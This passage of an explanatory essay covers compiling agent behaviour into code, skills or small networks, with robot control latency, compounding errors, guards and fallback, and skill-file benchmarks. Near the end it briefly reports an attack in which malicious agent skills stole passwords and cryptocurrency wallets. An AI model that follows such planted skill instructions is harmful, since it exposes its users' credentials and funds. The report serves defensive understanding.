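Price cuts do not shorten the wait for an answer. At the speed Artificial Analysis measured, GPT-6 Astra writes a token about every 21 milliseconds. It could write only two tokens in the 50 milliseconds that Laird allows for a real-time decision, even if it started immediately. A hundred tokens of reasoning take about two seconds. Models that need fewer tokens answer sooner, so the fall from 43 million to 5 million tokens on the mathematics problems improves speed as well as cost. This may be fast enough for office work.

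Conversation leaves less time for each response. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay by a roboticist at the humanoid-robot company 1X, compares activities by how often they require a new decision. According to its 2025 figures, people in conversation respond to each other 5 to 10 times a second, and decide where to look and where to put their hands and feet about 10 times a second. A large language model took about 500 milliseconds to produce its first token, and voice assistants took 500 to 1,000 milliseconds to reply. The support-ticket model in Jaber and Jaber's tests took 904 milliseconds, which is in the same range.

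A late reply in conversation still has some value. The essay compares talking to a voice assistant with phoning a friend on a bad line, where both people have to wait their turn. But a robot that has started to tip over needs a correction within a small fraction of a second, because no correction will help once it has fallen.

It would be very hard to run a large model in a controller that acts a thousand times a second, which has one millisecond for each decision. The trillion-weight Kimi K2.6 takes nearly that long just to move its weights out of memory, even on a rack of 72 chips that no robot could carry.

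### Robots with a slow part and a fast part

Many robot makers therefore use two or more networks that run at different speeds. Figure's *Helix*, introduced in 2025 to control a humanoid's upper body, has a vision-language model with 7 billion weights. The model takes images of the scene and an instruction such as "Pick up the ketchup", and produces a single vector that represents what the robot should do. It updates this vector 7 to 9 times a second. A second network, with 80 million weights, combines the latest vector with its own visual input and sets the position of the wrists, fingers, torso and head 200 times a second. Figure calls the slow network System 2 and the fast one System 1, after Kahneman's terms.

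The fast network runs without waiting for the slow one. It uses the most recent vector available and takes about 25 actions for each new one. That vector describes a slightly out-of-date scene, so Figure built the same delay into the training examples. If a partner robot moves its hand, the fast network can follow the hand immediately while the slow one is still processing the previous image.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* extends this design to the legs:

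| Part of Helix 02 | What it does | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Understands the scene and the instruction, and chooses what to do next | Slow |
| System 1 | Turns camera images and touch into target positions for every joint | 200 times a second |
| System 0, with 10 million weights | Keeps the robot balanced and carries out the movements | 1,000 times a second |

In Figure's demonstration, the robot took four minutes to unload and reload a dishwasher, a job of 61 separate actions.

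Other companies have built similar systems. *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's open model for humanoids, also joins a vision-language model to a faster network that produces movements. It has 2.2 billion weights in total, according to a talk summary from the conference organiser AI Engineer. In June 2026 the Chinese company Galbot released a balance and movement controller that computes its output in 0.39 milliseconds, according to 机器之心's *超越SONIC！人形机器人“小脑”的GPT时刻来了* (2026).

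Engineers can also hide some of a larger model's delay. *MIT-Developed VLA Framework Cuts Robot Execution Latency by 11 Times* (McLeod, 2026) describes a system that computes the robot's next movements while it is still carrying out the current ones, based on a prediction of where the robot will be by then. This supports the view that general models can take over more of the fast work. But predicting the robot's own movements does not account for unexpected events, such as a glass starting to slip.

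Helix's 7-billion-weight model would have to run about 25 times faster to replace the system's fast network. If robot chips improved by 49 per cent a year, the rate at which AI chips' performance per dollar has grown, this would take about eight years without other improvements. By then, designers would probably want a larger model for the slow part, so the speed gap might remain.

### Where the fast controllers came from

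These robots show that acting in the physical world requires a fast path, but not that the path has to come from deliberate reasoning. Their makers trained the fast networks in other ways. For the original Helix, people operated robots by remote control for about 500 hours, and the networks learned to reproduce their movements. A vision-language model labeled each recorded movement with an instruction that might have led to it, but did not generate the movements themselves.

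Figure trained System 0 on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. The model imitated these movements in over 200,000 simulated environments at once, where it could learn by trial and error how to stay upright. NVIDIA trained GR00T N1 on videos of people, real and simulated robot movements, and synthetic data.

A supporter of compiling might reply that the people in the recordings had once learned their skills deliberately, so the robots inherited routines those people had already compiled. That may be true of loading a dishwasher, but it is much less plausible for balance, since toddlers learn to stand without reasoning about how to move their ankles.

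Some fast routines are poorly suited to program code. System 0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. A program works well for subtracting thirty minutes from an alarm time, but the forces on a walking robot carrying a stack of bowls are very hard to write down as rules.

Figure's latest model relies even more on examples. IT之家's *人形机器人可“自主做家务”，Figure发布Helix 2.5模型* (2026) reports that the company first trained Helix 2.5 on a large collection of human behaviour, then adapted it to tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. It tested the robots in 30 homes where it had collected no data. The broad training raised the success rate from 8 to 56 per cent, with the data for each chore unchanged. Figure still had to supply examples of every chore. A robot would really be compiling if it could work out a new chore slowly and then train its own fast network on the result, and it would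 need far fewer examples.

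## Reliability: random errors, outdated routines and fallback

Figure's robot had to complete 61 actions in a row to unload and reload the dishwasher. If each action had a 99 per cent chance of succeeding, the whole job would succeed only 54 per cent of the time. An agent that chooses every step afresh has the same problem, because each choice can go wrong. Ordinary code can repeat a step a million times without such errors, which is a reason to compile long tasks even when an agent is fast and cheap enough. But code also repeats any mistake it contains, and it keeps running after the conditions its author assumed have changed.

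### How errors add up

Suppose each step of a task succeeds with probability *p*, and an error at one step doesn't affect the chance of an error at another. The probability that all *n* steps succeed is then

*p*^*n*

If each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time, a task of 1,000 steps succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps a model can complete with a chosen probability of success, *s*:

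*n* = ln *s*/ln *p*

This gives an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99 per cent per-step accuracy, 693 at 99.9 per cent and 6,931 at 99.99 per cent. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent looks like hardly any progress on a test of single steps, but it makes tasks ten times as long feasible.

The formula assumes that a single error ruins the task and is never corrected. If a check after each step catches nine errors in ten and the model redoes those steps, the error rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. The chance of completing 1,000 steps then rises from 37 to 90 per cent.

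Voting can reduce errors further. If the model answers each step three times and the majority answer is used, a step goes wrong only when at least two answers are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. All 1,000 steps then succeed 99.7 per cent of the time. This works only if the errors are independent. If the model misreads an instruction the same way every time, all three answers will be wrong.

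### Long runs of simple steps

Sinha and colleagues tested how well language models carry out a long task when given exact instructions. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without using a chain of thought.

All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, the open model Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy also fell as the run went on, which the simple formula does not account for.

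To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. The more errors a model had in its history, the more likely it was to make another on the hundredth turn. Very large models stayed nearly perfect over 100 turns when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Language models learn to continue text with whatever is likely to come next, which after a series of errors is another error.

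Asking ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not fix this problem. It disappeared only in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Their accuracy on the hundredth turn held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Written reasoning also let models do many more additions in one turn. At 80 per cent success, even very large models managed no more than six without it, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 with it and GPT-5 managed 2,176, or roughly one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and the gap between them shows that a small difference in error rate can make a large difference to how many steps a model completes.

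### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In the same year, researchers argued about a similar failure on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, so six disks take 63 moves and ten take 1,023. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple found that reasoning models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success fell to zero with more. They concluded that such models give only an "illusion of thinking".

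Sinha and colleagues disagree. They argue that the models knew the plan but failed to carry it out, because they followed the correct method for many moves before they went wrong. But a constant error rate would not explain the whole pattern. A model that completes 63 moves 90 per cent of the time should complete the 255 moves for eight disks about 65 per cent of the time at the same error rate. Either the later moves were less reliable, as in the addition experiment, or something else stopped the models from finishing.

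Another objection is that a model doesn't need to write out the moves, because a short program can produce all 1,023 of them without a mistake. Using a program is the practical choice for any task whose steps follow exact rules, though this doesn't settle whether the models were reasoning.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can carry out a very long task if a system corrects errors at each step. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before it answers.

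Each call to the model covers a single move. The model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returns the next move and the position that results. It never sees the rest of the history, so earlier mistakes cannot influence it. MAKER keeps asking until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. If each answer is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

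1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

If each answer is right 99.9 per cent of the time, a system that requires a lead of two votes at each step would complete the whole puzzle about 35 per cent of the time, and one that requires a lead of three would do so 99.9 per cent of the time. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only a few more votes per step. Voting on longer stretches of work is far less efficient, because two attempts at a long stretch seldom match exactly. That may be why Sinha and colleagues gained little from majority voting.

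MAKER also throws away any answer that has the wrong format or exceeds 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. Discarding the flagged answers mattered mostly because their errors tended to occur together on the same moves, where a wrong answer could win the vote. Even with this filter, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

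The result is impressive, but MAKER needed at least three million model calls for a task that a few lines of code can do. The researchers supplied the strategy, and every move had only one right answer, which made the votes easy to compare. The system is also partly a routine itself, because fixed code divides up the task, counts the votes and passes each position to the next call. It would be most useful where each step needs some judgement but several attempts can still produce the same answer.

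### Long tasks in late 2026

Agents now complete far longer tasks than these experiments might suggest, partly because they can write and run code for the repetitive parts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

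The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent whatever assumptions were used. A consistent error in the human task times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

A firm that wants a task done every day needs far more than 50 per cent success. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If failures occurred at a constant rate, a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent would correspond to one of about 23 minutes at 99 per cent. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives evidence that failures are less random than that. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded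 on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where trying again helps.

Results are also weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Without human help, OpenAI's agents complete 46 per cent of the two- to four-hour research tasks that its staff give them (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

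No one would compile most of these tasks. An alarm change or a refund takes a person a few minutes, and agents rarely fail at such tasks. The AppWorld agent, for example, solved 29 of its 30 cases. Compounding error is therefore a weak reason to compile a short chore for one person, but a stronger one when a firm repeats the chore thousands of times or when one job contains thousands of similar steps.

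### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Compiling replaces errors that vary from run to run with errors that repeat. Suppose an agent is asked to remove songs released before 2021, and in one run in a hundred it also removes songs from 2021. The mistake affects a few users at random, and running the agent again on a fresh copy of the library would usually give the right result. A program that tests for "2021 or earlier" makes the mistake for every user who has songs from that year, and running it again or taking a majority vote over several copies would give the same wrong result.

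The repeated error is easier to find and fix, though. Any test that includes a song from 2021 reveals it, and a programmer can correct one comparison and rerun the test to confirm the fix. A tester would have to run the same case about 300 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the agent's error. Rewording the agent's instructions might make the error rarer without getting rid of it.

Compiling also makes reliability depend on how many different situations the program has to handle. A loop that removes 1,000 songs runs the same few lines each time, so its chance of error does not grow with every song. Random errors remain only in the steps that still call a model. If everything else works, a program with two such calls, each right 99.5 per cent of the time, is right about 99 per cent of the time.

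A small trained network has some of the disadvantages of both. If it always returns its most likely answer, it repeats a mistake whenever it gets the same input. A slightly different wording may still produce another answer, and there is no faulty line of code to correct.

### Routines that outlast their conditions

A routine can become wrong even if it doesn't change. A driver who absent-mindedly takes the usual route to the office instead of driving to dinner will notice on arrival, but a program may not check whether its result is what the user wanted.

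Some changes bring new kinds of requests. If an online shop starts selling furniture, for example, customers will begin to ask about assembly, and a guard that compares new requests with old ones may detect these questions. Other changes alter the right answer to a familiar request. If the shop lowers its limit for automatic refunds from $50 to $30, an old routine will keep approving $40 claims. The guard cannot detect the new limit because the claims look exactly as they did before.

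The shop can avoid this error by having the routine read the current limit on every run instead of storing it. To catch changes that nobody foresaw, it can run a small sample of requests through both the routine and the general model and compare the answers. With 10,000 requests a day and a sample of 1 per cent, a change that makes 5 per cent of the routine's answers wrong would produce about five disagreements on the first day. The comparison works only if the model has the current policy.

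An agent that reasons through each task afresh can still act on outdated information, because it may rely on old notes. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) survey agents that keep information between tasks. They warn that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence because the search system ranks it higher, and that a skill learned from one success can run in a situation it no longer fits. They classified 435 works and found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving such information than on correcting it or undoing its effects.

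### How guards and fallback work

A guard and a fallback let a system use a routine for familiar requests without relying on it for everything. A typical arrangement works like this:

1. The system compares a new request with those the routine has handled before and calculates how different it is.
2. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the general model takes the request.
3. Otherwise the routine runs, with further checks along the way, such as the screen checks in *PreAct*.
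4. If a check fails, the routine stops, and the model receives the request along with a record of the actions already completed.
5. The system saves the model's solution for use in a later version of the routine.

Without a record of completed actions, the model might repeat a payment the routine has already made. Checks are therefore most useful just before an irreversible action.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. AUTO, the compiler that Jaber and Jaber built, bases it on past requests. It measures how much each recorded request differs from the others by comparing their three-letter sequences. With 19 recorded support tickets, for example, AUTO sets the threshold at the 18th smallest difference to accept about 90 per cent of similar tickets in future, or at the 12th smallest to accept about 60 per cent. This method, conformal calibration, controls how many familiar requests the guard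 turns away. It does not guarantee a limit on how many unfamiliar requests get through, because the recorded requests include no unfamiliar ones.

A made-up example shows the trade-off between coverage, the share of requests the routine handles, and error. Of 1,000 requests, 900 are familiar and 100 are of a new kind. The routine is right on 99 per cent of the familiar requests and 40 per cent of the new ones, while the model is right on 97 per cent of both.

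| | No routine | Loose guard | Tight guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar requests the routine handles | 0 | 882 | 720 |
| New requests the routine handles | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| Requests the model handles | 1,000 | 58 | 270 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 47 | 21 |

The routine saves the most money with the loose guard, but it makes the system less accurate than the model alone. Tightening the guard makes the system more accurate than the model alone while still avoiding 73 per cent of the calls. If a model call costs half a cent, the tighter guard costs about a dollar more and prevents about 25 errors, which is worthwhile unless errors are almost harmless.

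The fallback also needs spare capacity. If a routine normally handles 95 per cent of requests and an app redesign makes its guard reject every request, the model has to handle twenty times as many requests as usual.

### AUTO's pipeline and its census

Jaber and Jaber argue that every general intelligence must contain a compiler of this kind, and they tested theirs on several office tasks. They work for RightNow AI, which built AUTO, and they designed both the system and its benchmark.

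AUTO records every model call, tool call and decision in an agent's runs. It then searches for a short program, built from 17 basic operations, that reproduces the recorded answers. If it finds none, it prompts a large model for candidate programs, runs them on the recorded inputs and returns the failures to the model. It can also train a decision tree or a small network. Before using the result, AUTO replays every distinct recorded input and compares the answers with the agent's. If the match falls short of a preset standard, or if the comparison is impossible, AUTO produces nothing.

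Jaber and Jaber first measured how consistent the agent was. They ran each input at least twice through an agent based on GPT-5.4 mini and counted a step as consistent if the outputs were identical and error-free. Of 560 recorded steps, 87.1 per cent met this test. The figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks, because free-text summaries were consistent only 17.5 per cent of the time:

| Step | Consistent | Result of compiling |
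|---|---|---|
| Sorting support tickets | 100% | Matched the agent on 40 of 40 inputs |
| Choosing a route under a policy | 100% | Matched on 40 of 40 |
| Classifying inbox messages | 100% | Matched on 40 of 40 |
| Extracting details from text | 100% | No program found |
| Setting a message's priority | 92.5% | Refused, as the agent had contradicted itself on three inputs |
| Summarising a message | 17.5% | Refused, with 17 of 40 summaries acceptable |

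An agent's identical outputs on repeated inputs do not show that a program could reproduce its behavior on new ones. A table of stored answers would pass the same test but have no answer for a new ticket. In the extraction task, for example, the agent was perfectly consistent, but AUTO could not build the structured records the agent returned. At one point the large model proposed a program that gave the same answer to every input, and AUTO rejected it after trying it on another recorded input.

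Only the routing task has a reported test of compiling with some inputs withheld. With a quarter of them withheld, the program matched the agent on 36 of 40, exactly the required 90 per cent. The total suggests that the 40 include the 30 inputs used to build the program. If so, the program may have matched the agent on as few as six of the ten new inputs.

### Three hundred tickets

Jaber and Jaber then ran AUTO on a stream of 300 support tickets, with new categories appearing at three points. AUTO tried to compile a new version each time it had collected eight new texts. The researchers compared a guard set to accept about 90 per cent of familiar tickets with one set to accept about 60 per cent. They also varied the fallback, using either a general-purpose prompt or the agent's own prompt:

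| | Loose guard, general prompt | Tight guard, general prompt | Tight guard, agent's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets the routine answered | 272 | 194 | 253 |
| Routine's answers that differed from the intended label | 48.9% | 28.4% | 53.8% |
| Versions compiled | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total cost, in millionths of a dollar | 7,770 | 33,387 | 2,775 |

With the loose guard, 133 of the routine's 272 answers were wrong, although the system reported no errors and answered most tickets at almost no cost. For example, it labelled 32 security tickets as software bugs because the routine had been compiled before the security category appeared and the guard let the tickets through.

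With the tight guard's stricter threshold, the routine answered 78 fewer tickets. Its wrong answers fell by the same number, to 55, while its right answers stayed at 139. But the general prompt produced labels outside the agreed set, so AUTO did not learn from its answers and the fallback costs continued. The total cost was nearly twice the 17,692 millionths of a dollar that Jaber and Jaber estimate for running the agent on every ticket.

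Using the agent's own prompt solved this problem. AUTO compiled three versions, and the cost fell to less than a sixth of the estimate for the agent. The routine agreed with the agent on 96.9 per cent of inputs that AUTO had recorded, but 125 of its 253 answers were for texts that AUTO had never recorded. When fraud tickets arrived, the guard accepted most of them because they were worded like billing tickets.

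Measured against the intended labels, this version was wrong more often than the one with the loose guard. Jaber and Jaber explain that the agent itself used only three of the six labels, so the routine copied an agent that could not do the task. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the error rates in the three tests do not measure the guard alone.

The saving needs similar caution because the 300 tickets contained only 56 different texts. A plain table of past answers would have called the agent only 56 times and cost about 3,300 millionths of a dollar, close to AUTO's 2,775. Most of the saving therefore came from exact repetition, and the experiment provides little evidence of how AUTO would perform on real tickets, which customers word in their own ways.

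### Reading and testing a routine before use

One advantage of code is that a person can read what it will do before running it. A reviewer can search a program for every command that deletes something or spends money and see which conditions lead to it. A program with six yes-or-no branches has at most 64 paths, so a tester can try them all. Reading the code can also reveal cases that the tests missed. If the alarm program subtracts thirty minutes from 00:10, the result should be 23:40 on the previous day, and a reviewer can see whether the code changes the date.

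Nobody can read a network's weights in this way, so a tester has to rely mainly on examples. If a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 random test cases, its true error rate on similar cases is probably below 0.1 per cent, but the test doesn't measure its error rate on other kinds of cases. Correcting a network also requires more testing than correcting code, where a changed line affects only what depends on it, because retraining the network to handle midnight correctly could change its answers at noon.

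Readable code can still be unsafe, because a model can write more of it than anyone has time to review, and a clear program can follow an outdated rule. Limiting what a routine can do helps in both cases. AUTO runs its programs in a sandbox, where a program that needs no tools has no access to files or the network. A program that needs tools must call them through a single function that counts and names each call.

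A system can restrict a network to choosing from a fixed list of options, with ordinary code carrying out the choice. A network that reads alarm requests could then pick the wrong alarm, but it could not delete the user's contacts. A reviewer still has to test how often the network chooses wrongly, but can read the code to see what the worst choice would do.

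## How routines are acquired and checked

A reviewer reading the alarm program can confirm that it moves the wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier and never accesses the user's contacts, but can't tell from the code that other users will ask for a later alarm. To trust a routine, someone also has to know which cases the learner encountered and how it got feedback on whether it had handled them correctly.

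Two surveys divide skill acquisition by agents into stages. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists seven, and *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists nine. In outline, an agent notices that a task recurs, works out what varies, writes a general procedure, tests it, stores it, and later revises or retires it. A mistake at an early stage can go uncorrected through all the later ones.

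### Noticing that a task recurs

Only some sequences of steps from a past run are worth saving. Badhe and colleagues describe searching for sequences that make a predictable change to the world and leave fewer choices to make later. Finding the wake-up alarm and setting its new time would qualify, but reading the clock app's documentation would not, because it changes nothing.

The system also has to recognise when two runs are attempts at the same kind of task. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain that their company's product, Zep Agent Skills, compares the purpose of each run, a summary of what happened and the names of the tools the agent used. It ignores details such as account numbers, so two runs don't count as similar merely because they concern the same customer. If the match is too uncertain, it doesn't learn from the run. It also counts a failed attempt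 and its successful retry as one piece of evidence, since both concern the same case.

### What a single trace leaves open

García-Carrasco and colleagues measured how many traces their compiler needed for the three AppWorld families. Programs compiled from one trace solved 10 of 10 new cases for artists, 4 of 10 for alarms and 2 of 10 for songs. Those compiled from three traces solved all 10 in each family, and further traces made no difference.

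Suppose the only trace shows an agent moving the wake-up alarm 40 minutes earlier. Requests in this family can involve the wake-up or bedtime alarm, an earlier or later time, and any of six amounts. The trace doesn't show whether each of these three features is fixed or variable, so eight different procedures would reproduce it exactly. Rerunning the program on the recorded case cannot distinguish between them, because all eight pass.

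The compiler treated the one label and direction it was given as part of the procedure. The song program had the same fault in its comparison, handling "before 2021" but not "in or after 2021". One trace was enough for the artist requests, probably because they differ only in genre and number of followers, which don't change the procedure. The faulty alarm and song programs still passed 59 and 54 of their 80 individual checks, so a user who looked only at part of the result might have thought they worked.

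A second trace helps only if it shows a relevant variation missing from the first. If one user in ten asks for a later alarm, three randomly chosen traces will include no such request 73 per cent of the time, and it takes 29 traces to have a 95 per cent chance of including one. Three were enough in AppWorld because each family had only six to eight distinct requests. García-Carrasco and colleagues warn that a family with some variation missing from the first three traces could still fail after ten.

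A compiler can also produce programs that allow for wording not found in the traces. Five of the nine programs made from three, five or ten traces used a model to read one value from the request, such as the cutoff year. This added a model call to every run, but it avoided the fixed rules that tied the single-trace programs to one phrasing.

### Learning from one explained example

Explanation-based learning can generalise from one example because it uses a theory of the domain, but gaps or errors in that theory can make the learned rule wrong. Suppose a robot pushes open an office door while its owner stands nearby with a key card. If the robot's theory covers hinges and latches but not card readers, its explanation will leave out the card, and the robot will learn that it can open the door without its owner's card.

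Learning from many examples can correct this mistake without any theory, but only if some of the examples show the robot at the door without its owner. Adding more runs with the owner present would not help. A system that learns from one explained example doesn't need this variety, but the knowledge it uses to explain the example must be correct.

A language model's extensive knowledge of doors and alarms can explain why a procedure succeeded, but it does not determine which requests users will make. The AppWorld compiler was a language model and surely had the knowledge that alarms can be moved later as well as earlier, yet it compiled only the direction in the trace. A template of the possible requests, like the one Sabouri and colleagues supplied for FlashScript, provides the missing information.

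### Skill files written by people and by models

The best-known test of written routines is *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 87 tasks in fields such as finance, science and software. Each task comes with skill files that people chose or wrote, and with automatic tests of the result. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and agent software with and without the files. The files raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, a gain of 16.6 points. Gains for individual combinations ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points.

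On three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skill files. One session studied the task and wrote the files without solving it, then a new session attempted the task with only those files. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files. Sometimes the second session never found the files, and sometimes it followed wrong advice that was stated confidently. Writing the files could also interfere with the work that followed.

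Jiang and colleagues report that, on an earlier version of the benchmark, curated files raised scores by 16.2 points and self-written ones lowered them by 1.3. The two losses are not directly comparable because the tasks have changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) found that the current version shares only 79 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and that some of those 79 have new instructions or skills.

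The gain from curated files is also larger than an ordinary user should expect. Li and colleagues rejected tasks on which skill files made no measurable difference, and took their files from the best quarter of those available. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) found only a small average gain from human-written skills across 607 tasks from three benchmarks. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that the benefit fell substantially when agents had to choose the files themselves, including from a collection of 34,000.

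In SkillsBench, short files raised pass rates by 19 points, while comprehensive documentation raised them by less than one. Some files prescribed a long procedure where a simple one would have worked, much as people kept using Luchins's water-jar formula on problems that had a simpler solution. Li and colleagues suggest that each file should state where it does not apply and offer a simpler alternative.

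### Testing reverses the result

An agent that writes a skill before trying the task has nothing to check it against. *FinSkillBench* (2026) attributes the poor results of self-written skills to this and to the extra work of writing and reloading a file within a 12-turn limit. This explanation suggests that the same agent might write useful skills if it could test and correct them over several attempts.

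Other experiments support this. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), agents first attempted 75 SkillsBench tasks, then wrote skills from those attempts and tried the same tasks again. All three agents improved, even though 28 to 31 tasks had no usable skill and counted as failures. The strongest agent's score rose from 47 to 53 per cent.

The clearest reversal comes from Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, who had an agent improve its skill files by studying its own runs. The agent diagnoses a failure, proposes a change and tests it. A separate reviewer, which never sees the agent's reasoning, then accepts or rejects the change. It rejects any new version that the agent never opened during the test, because a better score in that case could only be luck. The same small model, GPT-6 Luna, did all the work in the main experiment. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, the results were:

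| Skill files available | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Files the agent wrote beforehand | 42.9% |
| None | 45.5% |
| Files that people wrote or chose | 56.4% |
| Files the agent revised after test runs | 60.7% |

When it had test results, the model that wrote harmful instructions without feedback could therefore write better ones than people did. It succeeded 30.5 per cent of the time on 19 tasks that it had never solved alone or with human-written files. Improving one skill took about 8.7 million input tokens, which would cost less than a dollar at this autumn's price for OpenAI's small Luna model. The method works only where software can score the result reliably, so it would not suit a skill such as writing a tactful letter.

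### Learning from a stronger model's successes

A weaker model can also use procedures that a stronger model has already tested. Chalef and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt tasks in three benchmarks, whose own tests determined which attempts had succeeded. Zep then turned the successful traces into skill files. One model proposed each procedure and cited the recorded events that supported it, and another checked each claim against those events. Three cheaper models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then attempted the same tasks with and without the files:

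| | Bank customer service | AppWorld | Office operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 97 | 147 | 625 |
| Opus 5.5's pass rate | 57.2% | 97.3% | 52.8% |
| Cheaper models without skills | 13.1–46.4% | 68.5–92.7% | 27.7–49.9% |
| Cheaper models with skills | 21.6–52.8% | 87.3–98.0% | 37.9–58.3% |
| Gain in points | 5.2–15.5 | 4.5–18.8 | 8.4–11.4 |

The cheaper models improved with skills in all 26 combinations of model, benchmark and reasoning effort. In office operations, each model did better with skills at its lowest effort than without them at its highest. The same was true of two models in AppWorld but only one in banking. A stored procedure can therefore improve results more than additional reasoning does, though this depends on the task and the model.

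Nearly all the gain in banking came from tasks that Opus had solved. The cheaper models gained 17 points on tasks where Opus had succeeded in all four attempts, and 0.6 points on tasks where it had never succeeded. Some of the banking skills included the names of tools that an agent would otherwise have had to find in the bank's documents, so part of the gain may have come from knowing those names rather than from a better procedure.

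The AppWorld results leave it unclear how general these skills were. Each scenario had three variants with different values. When a skill cited the trace of a particular variant, the cheaper models gained 5.9 to 22.2 points on that variant. On other variants in the same scenarios, their scores changed by between −1.4 and +2.1 points in all but one case. A fully general procedure should have helped with those too, although many may already have been easy. In one scenario, one variant asked for songs the user had "liked and downloaded" and another asked for songs the user had "liked or downloaded". The compiler kept only one of these rules, and two of the model settings did worse as a result.

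Simulated housework provides better evidence of transfer. The small model Qwen3-8B learned from its own runs and then worked in unfamiliar rooms. Learning raised its success rate from 42.8 to 75.4 per cent when every prompt contained the same worked example, and from 74.6 to 82.8 per cent when the example matched the type of task. Zep tested its own product, but its results fit the pattern in Tao's experiment that skills help when someone or something has checked the procedure.

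### Storing a routine and knowing when to drop it

A routine that passed its first test still needs watching. Zep ranks stored skills by combining the evidence behind each one with its later record, using

*w* = (*k* × *n*/(*n* + 1) + *s*)/(*k* + *t*)

Here, *n* is the number of separate cases that support the skill, and *s* is its number of successes in *t* later uses with independently checked results. The constant *k* sets how much the original evidence counts. If *k* is 4, a skill that rests on one case starts with a weight of 0.5, and one that rests on four cases starts at 0.8. Three failures in a row reduce these weights to 0.29 and 0.46. Of two skills with the same record of use, the one with less original evidence always has the lower weight.

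Zep uses a stricter measure, the lower end of a 95 per cent confidence interval, to decide whether a skill is established. A skill that has succeeded in ten out of ten uses scores only 0.72. An agent's own report of success doesn't count towards either measure. The service can retire a new skill that nobody uses, though this could remove an emergency procedure that nobody has needed yet. If someone deletes a trace, every skill that cites it is unavailable until the service repairs that skill.

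Skills from strangers need a different kind of check, because an agent follows them as instructions. Jiang and colleagues describe an attack in which nearly 1,200 malicious skills entered a large marketplace for agents and stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Testing whether such a skill completes its advertised task could miss the theft.

### When the routine goes into weights

A skill file can record a procedure after one success, but a network usually needs many examples to learn one. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried to reduce this need with SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training examples. After reading a passage, the model wrote out its implications and trained on them. When it answered questions about such passages without seeing them again, its accuracy rose from 33 to 47 per cent. The test covered facts rather than procedures,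 but the same approach could produce variations on a single successful run.

New training can also destroy old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add one to other digits, then trained it to add two. After a single round of the new training, the network could no longer answer the earlier sums correctly. Training adjusts weights to reduce errors on the new examples, even if older abilities depend on those weights.

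One remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. Another, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, makes important weights harder to change. Training minimises

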